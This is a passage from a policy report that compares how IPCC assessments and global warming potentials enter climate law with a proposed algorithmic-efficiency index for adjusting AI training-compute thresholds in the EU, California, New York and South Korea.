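France has accused unnamed countries of deliberately delaying the reports. Kari De Pryck told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, but that some of the concerns about inclusion were legitimate. Outsiders can't easily tell obstruction from legitimate concerns, because either can lead a government to ask for more time.

The dispute has spread to other business. In Bangkok, delegates argued over whether the timetable belonged on the agenda and failed to approve the minutes of three previous sessions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Germany, France and others wanted the minutes to show who had said what. India objected that the number of countries on each side was irrelevant in a body that works by consensus.

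Long disputes also make approval less inclusive than it is meant to be. The 2025 session in Hangzhou overran by more than 30 hours, so many small delegations had left before the final decisions (Carbon Brief, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*).

The United States pulled out of the Hangzhou session days before it began, according to the news site CarbonCopy. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC altogether. Consensus procedures give a powerful country influence over the text but do not prevent it from leaving. The deadlock continued after the United States left.

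The 65th session, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, was the sixth failure to agree on a timetable. Delegates narrowed seven possible timetables to four, all of which would complete the climate science report in April or May 2028. The last of the three reports would appear between September 2028 and July 2029, so after nearly three years of argument the fastest and slowest options were only ten months apart. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that Skea suspended the session without a decision on the timetable or the budget.

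Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC's secretariat could not have paid for everyday work or meetings, even with money it already held. Governments resumed the session online and agreed a partial budget early on 4 December. They again deferred the timetable, to a March 2027 meeting in Singapore. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed talks quotes Skea calling the deal a "severe compromise". A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries had been able to take part, after more than 30 had warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the climate science group, called the IPCC's announcement of the deal "optimistic" and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

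An efficiency index would give some governments an even stronger motive for delay. The threshold stays where it is until a new value appears, so a country that wanted lighter regulation could get it by asking for more time. If the reports miss the stocktake, Carbon Brief's experts expect governments to turn to other sources, such as the UN Environment Programme and the International Energy Agency. Governments waiting for a late index value could similarly turn to their own indexes.

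### What a seven-year cycle would do to a threshold

Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, close to the central estimate by Ho and colleagues. Over a seven-year assessment cycle:

84 months / 8 months = 10.5 halvings

2^10.5 ≈ 1,400

By the end of the cycle, a developer would need about 7 × 10^22 FLOP to match a model that once took 10^26. The table applies the same halving time to the IPCC's past cycles, using Carbon Brief's dates.

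| Assessment | Start | Synthesis report | Months | Fall in compute needed over that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | August 1990 | 21 | 6-fold |
| Second | February 1992 | December 1995 | 46 | 54-fold |
| Third | September 1997 | September 2001 | 48 | 64-fold |
| Fourth | April 2002 | November 2007 | 67 | 330-fold |
| Fifth | April 2008 | November 2014 | 79 | 940-fold |
| Sixth | October 2015 | March 2023 | 89 | 2,200-fold |

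Modest reforms would not solve this. A five-year cycle would still allow a fall of about 180-fold. Governments considered moving to one in 2017, to match the stocktake, but the group they set up to study this reached deadlock. The argument over the seventh assessment's timetable has lasted long enough for a fall of about 20-fold.

The formal reviews account for little of the delay. Three eight-week rounds, one for experts and two involving governments, take less than six months, during which efficiency would rise by about 60%. The approval session usually takes a week, or two if delegates meet online. Assessments take years mainly because they cover so much, and the pandemic and an unusually large number of special reports also slowed the sixth. A body that reviewed one number could keep these safeguards and still publish every year, provided governments did not have to negotiate each value.

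### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

Proposals for an "IPCC for AI" differ in which parts of the IPCC they would copy. In 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence modelled on the IPCC. The plan became GPAI, which did not produce IPCC-style assessments. In 2023 Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind, called for an independent, expert-led panel to keep governments informed about what AI can do and what is likely to come next. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 proposal put more emphasis on involving governments. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel has a plenary of governments that approves its text.

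IPCC assessments are slow more because of their breadth than because governments must approve them, and the first took less than two years. Speed is the most obvious objection to copying the IPCC, but the lack of public evidence about AI is a more serious obstacle. Climate scientists can draw on a large published literature, while AI companies keep much of the relevant data to themselves, and no review procedure can supply it, whoever approves the text.

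Government control is the hardest objection to answer. It creates the sense of ownership that the Carnegie Endowment values, but it also lets a few countries delay the work. A shared assessment also may not change what governments do. Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate official, told Carbon Brief that faster reports would not alter the "fundamental calculations of interest" behind climate politics. An index is a little different, because a country could write it into law in advance and then be bound by later values it might have voted against.

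### Approving a method instead of each value

Several parts of the IPCC procedure would suit an index. Publishing every comment with the authors' reply would show how a custodian had handled objections from AI companies. Review editors who had not worked on the calculation could check it. The IPCC also has a protocol for investigating and correcting errors, which developers would need if a mistake in the index brought their models under the law.

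Line-by-line approval does not suit a number, because delegates cannot soften it with careful wording. They can accept it, reject it or bargain over it, and bargaining would destroy its value as a measurement. A footnote recording one government's disagreement would leave the number unchanged, but it would also give that government a reason to use its own number.

Governments could instead approve the method once and let experts calculate the values. Delegates would settle the choices that depend on the law's purpose, such as the tests and the baseline. They could go through the method section by section, as they do when they adopt an overview chapter. The IPCC's guidelines for national greenhouse gas inventories work roughly this way, since governments accept the method and then apply it themselves. The IPCC's global warming potentials, which many laws use, also come from chapters that governments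 accepted without negotiating each line.

The IPCC's technical papers offer a partial model for publishing the yearly values. Each paper goes through two rounds of review of at least four weeks each, and its authors finalise it in consultation with the IPCC's elected officers, without a vote or approval by the plenary. At an eight-month halving time, efficiency would rise by about 17% during the minimum eight weeks of review. But technical papers may use only material from earlier IPCC reports, while an index needs new data every year. Technical papers also carry a notice that the plenary has not formally accepted or approved them. An index would need a rule stating that approval of the method covers every value correctly calculated from it.

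Agreeing on a method for the index would still be political, because delegates could first try it on existing models and see whose would be covered. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates a yearly gain of fourfold or 20-fold, depending on which family of Llama models is used. After three years, a threshold that began at 10^26 FLOP would fall to 1.6 × 10^24 under the first estimate or 1.3 × 10^22 under the second. Governments might fight over that choice as fiercely as over any single value, but they would do so once instead of every year.

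The default when governments fail to agree would also matter. The IPCC needed a new decision to fund its work in 2027, so a deadlock nearly stopped that work. But when governments postponed a five-yearly review of its procedures in March 2026, the existing rules stayed in force. An index should work like those rules, with the old method continuing until governments approve a new one.

However, a blocked revision could leave an outdated method in place for years. Governments could reduce this risk by letting the experts make technical changes, such as replacing a benchmark on which the best models already score close to 100%, and requiring government approval only for changes to the purpose of the index. Some changes would be hard to classify. For example, a new benchmark with more mathematics might look like routine maintenance, but it could make the threshold fall faster.

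## How a scientific number enters law: global warming potentials

Climate law already relies on a disputed figure that scientists estimate and governments adopt. The global warming potential (GWP) of a gas is the warming that a tonne of it causes over a set period, relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2). Governments use GWPs to add up emissions of different gases, much as a regulator would use an efficiency index to compare AI models trained in different years. The IPCC publishes the values, and governments decide separately, under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which ones to use.

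### How scientists calculate a GWP

Suppose a kilogram of methane and a kilogram of CO2 enter the air on the same day. Scientists calculate how much energy each gas traps over the next H years and divide the first total by the second:

GWP(H) = ∫ a × M(t) dt / ∫ b × C(t) dt, with both integrals running from year 0 to year H

M(t) and C(t) are the amounts of methane and CO2 left in the air after t years, and a and b are the energy each gas traps per kilogram. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) lists the simplifications behind this formula. One is that every year up to H counts equally and later years don't count.

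The choice of H matters a great deal. Methane has an atmospheric lifetime of about 12 years, so it exerts roughly 80% of its effect in the first 20 years. The total effect of CO2 keeps growing for centuries and nearly quadruples between year 20 and year 100. In its fifth assessment (2013), the IPCC put methane's GWP at 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100.

Scientists cannot determine from physics alone which figure a law should use. The IPCC found no scientific argument for choosing 100 years over other periods, and called the choice a value judgement because it depends on how much weight people give to effects at different times. According to the UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023), IPCC authors told a UN meeting that using 100 years is consistent with discounting future damage by 3 to 5% a year, while using 20 years implies a rate above 10%.

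Scientists also have to choose what to compare. A GWP adds up the energy trapped over a period, while the global temperature change potential compares how much warmer the planet is at the end of that period. By the second measure, the fifth assessment gave methane a 100-year value of only 4. An efficiency index involves similar choices of test, pass mark and baseline, which can change the result even more.

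### How a provisional measure became the standard

The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, introduced the global warming potential (GWP) as a simple way to illustrate how hard it was to compare gases. It presented periods of 20, 100 and 500 years as "candidates for discussion" with no special significance. In 1997, governments made the 100-year version part of the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission limits for developed countries.

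The IPCC still recommended GWPs for long-lived gases in 2007, despite their known shortcomings. Its sixth assessment, in 2021, recommended no particular measure because the right choice depends on the purpose. By then the 100-year GWP was hard to replace. At the 2023 workshop, IPCC authors said they had used it in their own report on cutting emissions partly because most of the research did and partly because it matched the Paris Agreement's rules. They also had scientific reasons, including that it leads to fairly low-cost ways of limiting warming to 2°C. Many studies reported only combined totals, so the authors often could not recalculate the results with another measure.

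A custodian that published a trial efficiency index could start the same process. Once laws and research relied on the tests it first chose, replacing them would be difficult, even if nobody had meant them to last.

### Which report's values count

Methane's 100-year GWP has changed several times since 1990. *Rethinking methane from animal agriculture* explains the changes up to the fifth assessment. The value rose from 21 to 23 in 2001 because scientists lowered their estimate of how much energy CO2 traps. A gas's GWP can therefore change even when scientists have learned nothing new about the gas itself. Later revisions reflected a better understanding of methane's effects on ozone and water vapour, and of how warming affects the carbon cycle.

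The law has been slow to follow the IPCC's revisions. According to the UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, the Kyoto Protocol required countries to use values that the IPCC had accepted and governments had also agreed on, so a new IPCC report did not change the required values until governments made a further decision. Any revision applied only to commitment periods agreed after it, so that a country's target would not become harder to meet partway through a period.

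| IPCC assessment | Methane's 100-year GWP | Use under UN climate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 21 | Kyoto's first period; developed countries' reports until 2015 and many developing countries' for longer |
| Third (2001) | 23 | Never adopted |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | Kyoto's second period; developed countries' reports from 2015 |
| Fifth (2013) | 28 | Reports under the Paris Agreement; all countries' reports by the end of 2024 |
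| Sixth (2021) | 27.0 to 29.8 | Not adopted so far |

In 2002, a year after the IPCC's third assessment raised methane's global warming potential to 23, governments decided that countries should keep using 21. In 2013 they chose the fourth assessment's 25 for developed countries, although the fifth assessment had already raised it to 28. The guidance for developing countries still used the 1995 values, so for several years countries converted methane at different rates, all taken from the IPCC.

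The Paris Agreement's reporting rules, decision 18/CMA.1 of 2018, require the fifth assessment's 100-year values, or those of a later report if governments agree to use them. A 2021 decision specified the table and excluded its separate, slightly higher value for methane from fossil fuels. In 2022 governments extended the same values to all reporting under the UNFCCC. The sixth assessment had been out for more than a year, but they wanted the UNFCCC's reporting rules to match the Paris Agreement's. The 2022 decision, published in draft as the UNFCCC's *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence*, applies until governments adopt another, and commits them to consider an update by 2028.

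Technical talks on GWPs are due to resume in 2027. The IPCC's next climate science report will appear in April 2028 at the earliest, so governments may have to review the values before they have new ones.

The delay has had one advantage. The fifth assessment gave methane a 100-year value of 28, or 34 if the effect of its warming on the carbon cycle was included. The IPCC thought the estimate that included this effect was probably better, but governments chose the table with 28. The sixth assessment included the effect as standard, found it to be smaller, and arrived at 27.0 to 29.8. A law that had followed the IPCC's preferred estimate would have raised methane's value from 25 to 34 and then reversed most of the increase.

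### The same emissions under three values

Imagine a country that emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 and 2 million tonnes of methane a year. To convert the methane into its CO2 equivalent, officials multiply its weight by the GWP:

2 million tonnes × 28 = 56 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent

| Value for methane | Methane (million tonnes CO2 equivalent) | Country's total | Methane's share |
|---|---|---|---|
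| 21 (second assessment, 100 years) | 42 | 142 | 30% |
| 28 (fifth assessment, 100 years) | 56 | 156 | 36% |
| 84 (fifth assessment, 20 years) | 168 | 268 | 63% |

If the law capped the country's emissions at 150 million tonnes, the same emissions would fall within the cap under the 1995 value but exceed it under the 2013 value. IPCC authors similarly warned at the 2023 workshop that if governments change how they measure emissions but keep the old target, they may unintentionally change how demanding it is.

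The period also affects which emissions a government cuts first. Suppose the country could spend the same money to avoid either 1 million tonnes of methane or 50 million tonnes of CO2. Over 100 years, the methane counts as 28 million tonnes of CO2, so cutting the CO2 looks better. Over 20 years, it counts as 84 million tonnes, so cutting the methane looks better.

### A shared method for national inventories

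A GWP is the same number for every country, whereas the IPCC's guidelines for national greenhouse gas inventories are a common method that each country applies to its own data. Decision 18/CMA.1, reproduced in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support*, requires countries to use the 2006 edition of these guidelines and any later version that governments agree on.

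In the simplest cases, officials multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, the amount of gas that each unit of the activity releases. For example, a country with 10 million cattle, each releasing 60 kg of methane a year, would report 600,000 tonnes of methane. Multiplying by 28, methane's global warming potential, gives 16.8 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. If national research found that each animal released 70 kg, the total would be 19.6 million tonnes. The number of cattle and the emission factor are national figures, but every country uses the same global warming potential.

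The rules encourage countries to develop their own emission factors. A country may also use its own methods if they suit its circumstances better and are consistent with the IPCC's, but it must explain them. It should use the same methods for every year it reports, and when it changes a method it must recalculate earlier years, so that the change in method does not look like a rise or fall in emissions. Countries must also estimate the uncertainty in their figures. Outside experts review the reports.

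Developing countries that lack the capacity to meet some requirements can use looser versions of them. Each country decides whether it needs this flexibility, and reviewers may not question that decision. This makes it easier for poorer countries to take part, but their figures may be less complete.

Agreeing on a method can be political too. *IPCC input into the second Global Stocktake still on the table* (2025), by the research institute Climate Analytics, describes how governments disagreed over whether a planned supplement to the guidelines should cover ways of removing CO2 from seawater and other water. Small island states and others objected that the techniques might harm the environment and that there was too little evidence they worked. Governments eventually agreed to one narrow chapter and left the more controversial techniques to a later expert meeting.

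An efficiency index would need both a common manual for counting training compute, like the inventory guidelines, and a single index value that every country uses, like a GWP.

### New York's 20-year accounting

A government can use the IPCC's science and still choose a different number. New York State's 2019 climate law compared the warming effects of gases over 20 years. This put more weight on methane, and therefore on natural gas, which is mostly methane. The state counted each tonne of methane as 84 tonnes of CO2.

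New York gave up this method on 26 May 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that switched to a 100-year period. A tonne of methane will count as 27.9 tonnes of CO2 if the state uses the latest IPCC report, according to Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State’s Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026). The state's emissions for 2023 come to 354 million tonnes under the old accounting and 191 million under the UN's, which is close to the new method. The change of period explains only part of that 46% difference, because the UN method also leaves out emissions from producing fuel that New York imports from other states.

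Hochul argued that the 100-year standard was more common, according to ESG Today's *New York Governor Strikes Deal to Push Back Climate Goals*. It is, and using it makes New York's figures easier to compare with others. But the state was also under pressure to enforce its own law. A court had ruled in October 2025 that officials had broken the law by failing to issue regulations. The amendments, passed two days before the appeal hearing, moved the deadline for those regulations to the end of 2028. Gas industry speakers at a bar association event said the 100-year period would benefit their business, according to S&P Global.

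The change also made the state's existing limits out of date. Regulators had set the 2030 limit at about 246 million tonnes under the old accounting. Under the UN method, New York's 2023 emissions were already well below that limit. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act* (2026) explains that the state must now recalculate its limits and revise its reporting rules.

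New York weakened its law by moving towards the international standard. The same could happen with an efficiency index. If a country's own index had risen faster than the international one, switching to the international index would raise the country's threshold, and its law would cover fewer models.

### Freezing one edition or following each new one

A law can refer to an outside figure in two main ways. A frozen reference names one edition, which applies until lawmakers change the reference. Under a following reference, each new edition applies automatically.

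The UN climate rules cite fixed versions of IPCC documents. The 2022 decision specifies the report, the appendix and the table. For Kyoto's second period, governments even specified a column in a list of corrections to the fourth assessment. A draft of the 2022 decision, published by the UNFCCC, included optional wording that would have tied any further decision to values from a later IPCC report. Governments left this wording out, so they remain free to choose other values or keep the old ones.

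Fixed references make the rules predictable and let governments decide whether to change them. US federal agencies face a similar restriction. When they write an outside document into a regulation, they adopt a particular edition, and later revisions have no legal effect until the agency approves them. The risk is that the figure becomes outdated. Just before developed countries changed values in 2015, they were still using a global warming potential of 21 for methane, a quarter below the latest estimate of 28.

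A following reference keeps the law up to date without another vote. But scientists who revise the figure also change people's legal duties, perhaps without intending to, and any mistake they make takes legal effect too. A target that lawmakers negotiated may become stricter or looser for reasons they never debated.

A law that required "the latest IPCC value" for methane would also leave a regulator or a court to choose among several numbers. The sixth assessment contains three 100-year values, depending on how scientists treat the CO2 that forms as methane breaks down. In *Which methane GWP value do I use?* (2024), Gillenwater and Benchimol of the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, a training organisation, recommend 29.8 for leaks from fossil fuel production and 27.9 for most other sources, and advise against using 27.0 at all.

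The current definition in New York's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Environmental Conservation Law Section 75-0101*, sets a period of 100 years but doesn't name an IPCC report, so state officials have to decide which one to use.

Freezing the value of an efficiency index would defeat its purpose. Governments took 11 years to move all countries to the fifth assessment's GWPs. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 177,000-fold in that time. A threshold tied to the index would have to follow new values, but the law could still freeze the method and name the exact series, as the UN decisions name a table.

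### Where the comparison with AI fails

A GWP estimates something that changes slowly. The IPCC expects the values will need updating as the atmosphere changes, but most revisions to methane's value have come from better knowledge, and its main 100-year figures have stayed between 21 and 30 for more than 30 years. By contrast, even a perfect value for an efficiency index would soon be out of date.

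The uncertainty is also much smaller for gases than for AI's efficiency gains. The IPCC's sixth assessment puts the global warming potential of fossil methane at 29.8, plus or minus 11, and past revisions have been small compared with that margin. Estimates of AI's efficiency gains differ so widely that, after two years, an index using the highest central estimate would be about 1,400 times as large as one using the lowest.

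Methane is also the same substance in every laboratory, so climate scientists can check one another's figures for how much energy a tonne of it traps. An oil company that hides a leak does not change those figures. An AI efficiency index, however, would depend on what secretive developers chose to disclose.

Errors also have different consequences. In the example above, raising methane's value by a tenth, from 28 to 30.8, would increase the country's total by less than 4%. But if a model is just below a compute threshold, its developer may have no duties, and a small revision to the index could subject the model to the full set of rules.

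## How national indices would come to differ

No government is yet known to adjust a compute threshold by an efficiency index. The EU, California, New York and South Korea have fixed thresholds in law, and their laws already differ in how developers must count a model's compute and in who can change the rule. Separate indexes would add to those differences.

### Where the thresholds stand

| Jurisdiction | Threshold (FLOP) | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 | Who can change the figure |
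|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 | Providers can contest the classification | In force; full enforcement powers since August 2026 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California | 10^26 | More duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force | The state legislature, after yearly official advice |
| New York | 10^26 | More duties for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The state legislature |
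| South Korea | 10^26 | Most advanced technology, and a risk of widespread serious harm | In force; most fines deferred for at least a year | The government, by amending a decree |

The AI Act directs the Commission to amend the EU's threshold by delegated act when developments such as better algorithms make that necessary. This is the closest any of the four comes to an indexed threshold. Once the Commission adopts an amendment, Parliament and the Council, where member governments sit, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If efficiency triples every year, efficiency rises by about a third in the first three months.

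In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The EU amended the AI Act in July through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The amendments postpone some deadlines, clarify how the law works in practice and add new requirements (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). They are not known to have changed the 10^25 threshold.

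California's threshold comes from *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a "frontier model". It must consider the thresholds in international standards, but it must align its advice with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. A federal index would therefore carry more weight in California than an international one. The department's advice is not binding, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold.

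The department must also aim for a definition that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Developers could apply an indexed threshold in advance if the state held each model to the value in force when its training started. Verification would be harder, because outsiders often cannot check a developer's compute.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a second test, a training cost above $100 million, but the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed that version on 27 March 2026. South Korea also borrowed its figure, in its case from a US national security memorandum, according to a September 2025 report in Asia Business Daily, which added that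 no model anywhere met the standard at the time. So governments can converge on a number without any international body, at least when the number is simple and somebody else has already defended it, but they can diverge again as soon as one of them amends its law.

South Korea could change its threshold quickly because it is set by a presidential decree, which the president signed on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The decree and the law behind it, the AI Basic Act, took effect the next day. The ministry in charge is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. It has also set up a working group to review the law. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include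 OpenAI and Microsoft, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable test.

The United States has no federal threshold. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set one at 10^26, but Congress has not passed it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that none of the three major proposals now before Congress would override stronger state laws, so a federal threshold might add to the states' thresholds without replacing them.

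### Different base values and purposes

With an index, a law applies to a model when

F × I(t) > T0

F is the model's training compute as that country counts it, I(t) is the country's index, and T0 is its threshold on the base date. Countries can differ on any of the three, and their interests can influence all of them.

Jurisdictions that shared an index would still have different thresholds if they started from different values of T0. Suppose the EU and California both applied an index that triples each year, starting today. After two years, their thresholds would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, still ten times apart. The EU's rule would cover models of a given size about two years before California's did.

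Jurisdictions might not even want their thresholds to move in the same direction. California's yearly review is meant to keep the definition on models "at the frontier". In the EU, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the Commission wants to examine only the leading ones. If a jurisdiction raised a threshold of 10^26 FLOP fourfold a year, the lower end of Erben and colleagues' estimate for the growth of frontier compute, it would reach 6.4 × 10^27 after three years. Another country could agree completely with the first about how fast efficiency had risen but lower the same threshold by an index that tripled each year. Its threshold would then be 3.7 × 10^24, about 1,700 times lower.

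SB 53 leaves room for the other purpose. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. An indexed threshold addresses this problem.

### Different rules for counting compute

Two laws that both say 10^26 can still cover different models.

| Jurisdiction | What counts towards the threshold | A distinctive rule |
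|---|---|---|
| EU | Pre-training, generating synthetic data, fine-tuning and other work that improves the model | For distilled models, the original model's compute can count too |
| California | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Integer operations count as well as floating-point ones |
| South Korea (draft notice) | Any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning | Developers may leave out work that made no substantial contribution to capability |

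The EU's counting rules come from guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published with an annex on training compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that the rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Companies have objected that much of this text never reaches the final training set.

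A developer might use 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to generate training text. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 9 × 10^25 without the synthetic data. California's SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its model falls below the law's threshold of 10^26. A country with the same threshold that counts synthetic data, as the EU does, would regulate the model.

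South Korea's draft creates a different uncertainty because, BSA complains, it does not define a "substantial contribution". A developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total, including 1.5 × 10^25 on an abandoned experiment, might subtract the experiment and report 9.5 × 10^25. The ministry could disagree with the developer about whether the experiment taught the company anything useful.

The jurisdictions also differ in how they treat companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 1.5 × 10^25 of its own. The new total, 1.05 × 10^26, exceeds South Korea's threshold. The company takes on the full set of safety duties if the model meets the other two conditions and the modification counts as "substantial", another term that BSA says the draft leaves undefined. In the EU, the company would not normally become the model's provider,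 because it added only a sixth of the original compute and the rule requires more than a third, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Even with identical counting rules, the totals would be approximate. The EU accepts estimates based on either the hardware or the model's design, provided they are accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A reported total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore correspond to a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a 30% error equals about three months of gains. That error is acceptable in a yearly index if the errors run in both directions, but developers near a threshold have a reason to choose the method that gives the lower total.

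The rules for counting compute affect a country's efficiency index as well as the total for each model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the EU includes the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model qualifies as a general-purpose model. If a country measured efficiency the same way, its index would rise more slowly and its threshold would stay higher for every developer. If it ignored the original model's compute, its index would rise faster, but it would count less compute for each distilled model.

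### Different data and test settings

National regulators would also work from different evidence. The European Commission can demand information from providers and evaluate their models. California requires a public report on each new frontier model, but the report need not include training compute. Each government would know most about the companies it regulates, so an index based partly on confidential reports would reflect a different group of developers in each country.

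Governments would find it hard to check one another's figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could verify each other's training runs. If governments let them in, inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. To confirm how the chips had been used, they might rerun part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such data centre exists yet. Most of the methods the paper reviews need years of development. Scher and Thiergart name algorithmic progress as one of the main difficulties, because a treaty violator would need fewer hidden chips each year.

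Capability scores vary too, even when testers examine the same model. National AI safety institutes have studied this in joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, answering from a supplied text without inventing facts, and working in several languages. The pilot aimed to improve testing methods and drew attention to how small differences in procedure can change results. Testers can word the instructions differently, run the model on different software, or disagree about what counts as a correct answer. A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are harder to test consistently because testers must also decide which tools to provide, how many attempts to allow and when to stop.

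These exercises did not measure algorithmic efficiency, but a small difference in scores can become a large difference in an index. Suppose that, with methods unchanged, ten times as much training compute raises a model's score on some test by 20 points. A 9-point difference between two institutes' scores for the same model would then be equivalent to a factor of 10^(9/20), or about 2.8, in compute. Nine points is about the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off. If each institute kept its own settings from year to year, much of the difference would cancel out, because an index compares each year with a base date. It would not cancel out if newer models gained more from the generous settings than older ones did.

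National indices could also differ because regulators test models in different languages. A Korean regulator might test in Korean and an American one in English. If developers improved their Korean training data faster than their English data, the Korean index would rise faster even though neither regulator had made a mistake.

### Two countries and one model

Suppose two countries start with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and count compute the same way. Country A's index doubles every year, and country B's quadruples. Both rates are well within the range of published estimates.

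| Years | Country A's threshold (FLOP) | Country B's threshold (FLOP) | Who regulates a new model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | Neither |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Neither |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Neither |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | B only |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | B only |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^22 | Both |

The law covers this model once the index passes 20, because 10^26 divided by 20 is 5 × 10^24. Country B's index takes log(20) / log(4), or about 2.2 years, to reach 20, and Country A's takes log(20) / log(2), or about 4.3 years. For the little over two years in between, only Country B regulates new models of this size.

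The developer may not escape B's rules by training the model in A. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes it as reaching developers who only deploy a model there. South Korea requires large foreign companies without an office there to appoint a local representative, for example if they have at least a million Korean users a day. If B's law works like these, the developer has to follow B's rules or keep the model out of B's market, so divergence allows less regulatory arbitrage than the thresholds alone suggest. But country A still has a capable model on its market that carries no special duties, and if the developer publishes the model's weights, people in B can download it anyway.

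### Who would want a fast or a slow index

A slow index suits a country whose companies have smaller training budgets and are trying to catch up. South Korea may be one. *AI 감속론에 복잡해진 한국 전략…속도조절도 '차등 적용'* (김, 2026) reported in September that Korean companies and academics did not want to slow AI development while competitors such as China continued. They preferred stronger safeguards when companies release and use AI products. A country with that outlook might tolerate a fast index if the duties began at release, but resist one if they began during training.

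The interests of a country with the largest developers are harder to predict. Those companies might lobby for a slow index to keep their smaller models out of the rules. But their biggest models would exceed almost any threshold, so a fast index would do them little harm and would bring cheaper rivals under the same law. After three years, DeepSeek-R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP would be above country B's threshold but below country A's.

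A fast index lets countries that mostly import AI oversee more foreign models with little burden on their own industry. But their regulators may not have enough staff to examine so many models, and some developers might withdraw from a small market.

Officials could get the index they wanted without falsifying anything, by adopting a published estimate that suited them or choosing a test on which progress is slow.

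### What Washington and Beijing might accept

The United States opposes giving international bodies authority over AI, and has voted against the UN panel and ordered a withdrawal from the IPCC. But at the UN vote, its delegate promised support for "like-minded nations" that develop AI in line with shared values, according to the Associated Press. This leaves room for an index shared among allies, but it also makes rival indices more likely, since China would have little reason to adopt one that the United States and its allies had designed without it.

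The United States and China do discuss AI with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, referred to keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

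Neither meeting is known to have addressed how to measure training compute or algorithmic efficiency. An incident channel needs much less agreement than an index, because each side can report an accident without accepting the other's tests. If the guardrails ever limited training runs, though, the two governments would need a common way to count compute and, later, a way to adjust the limit. Other countries could then follow the measurement set in a bilateral deal, much as an American figure spread to South Korea.

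### When countries have good reason to differ

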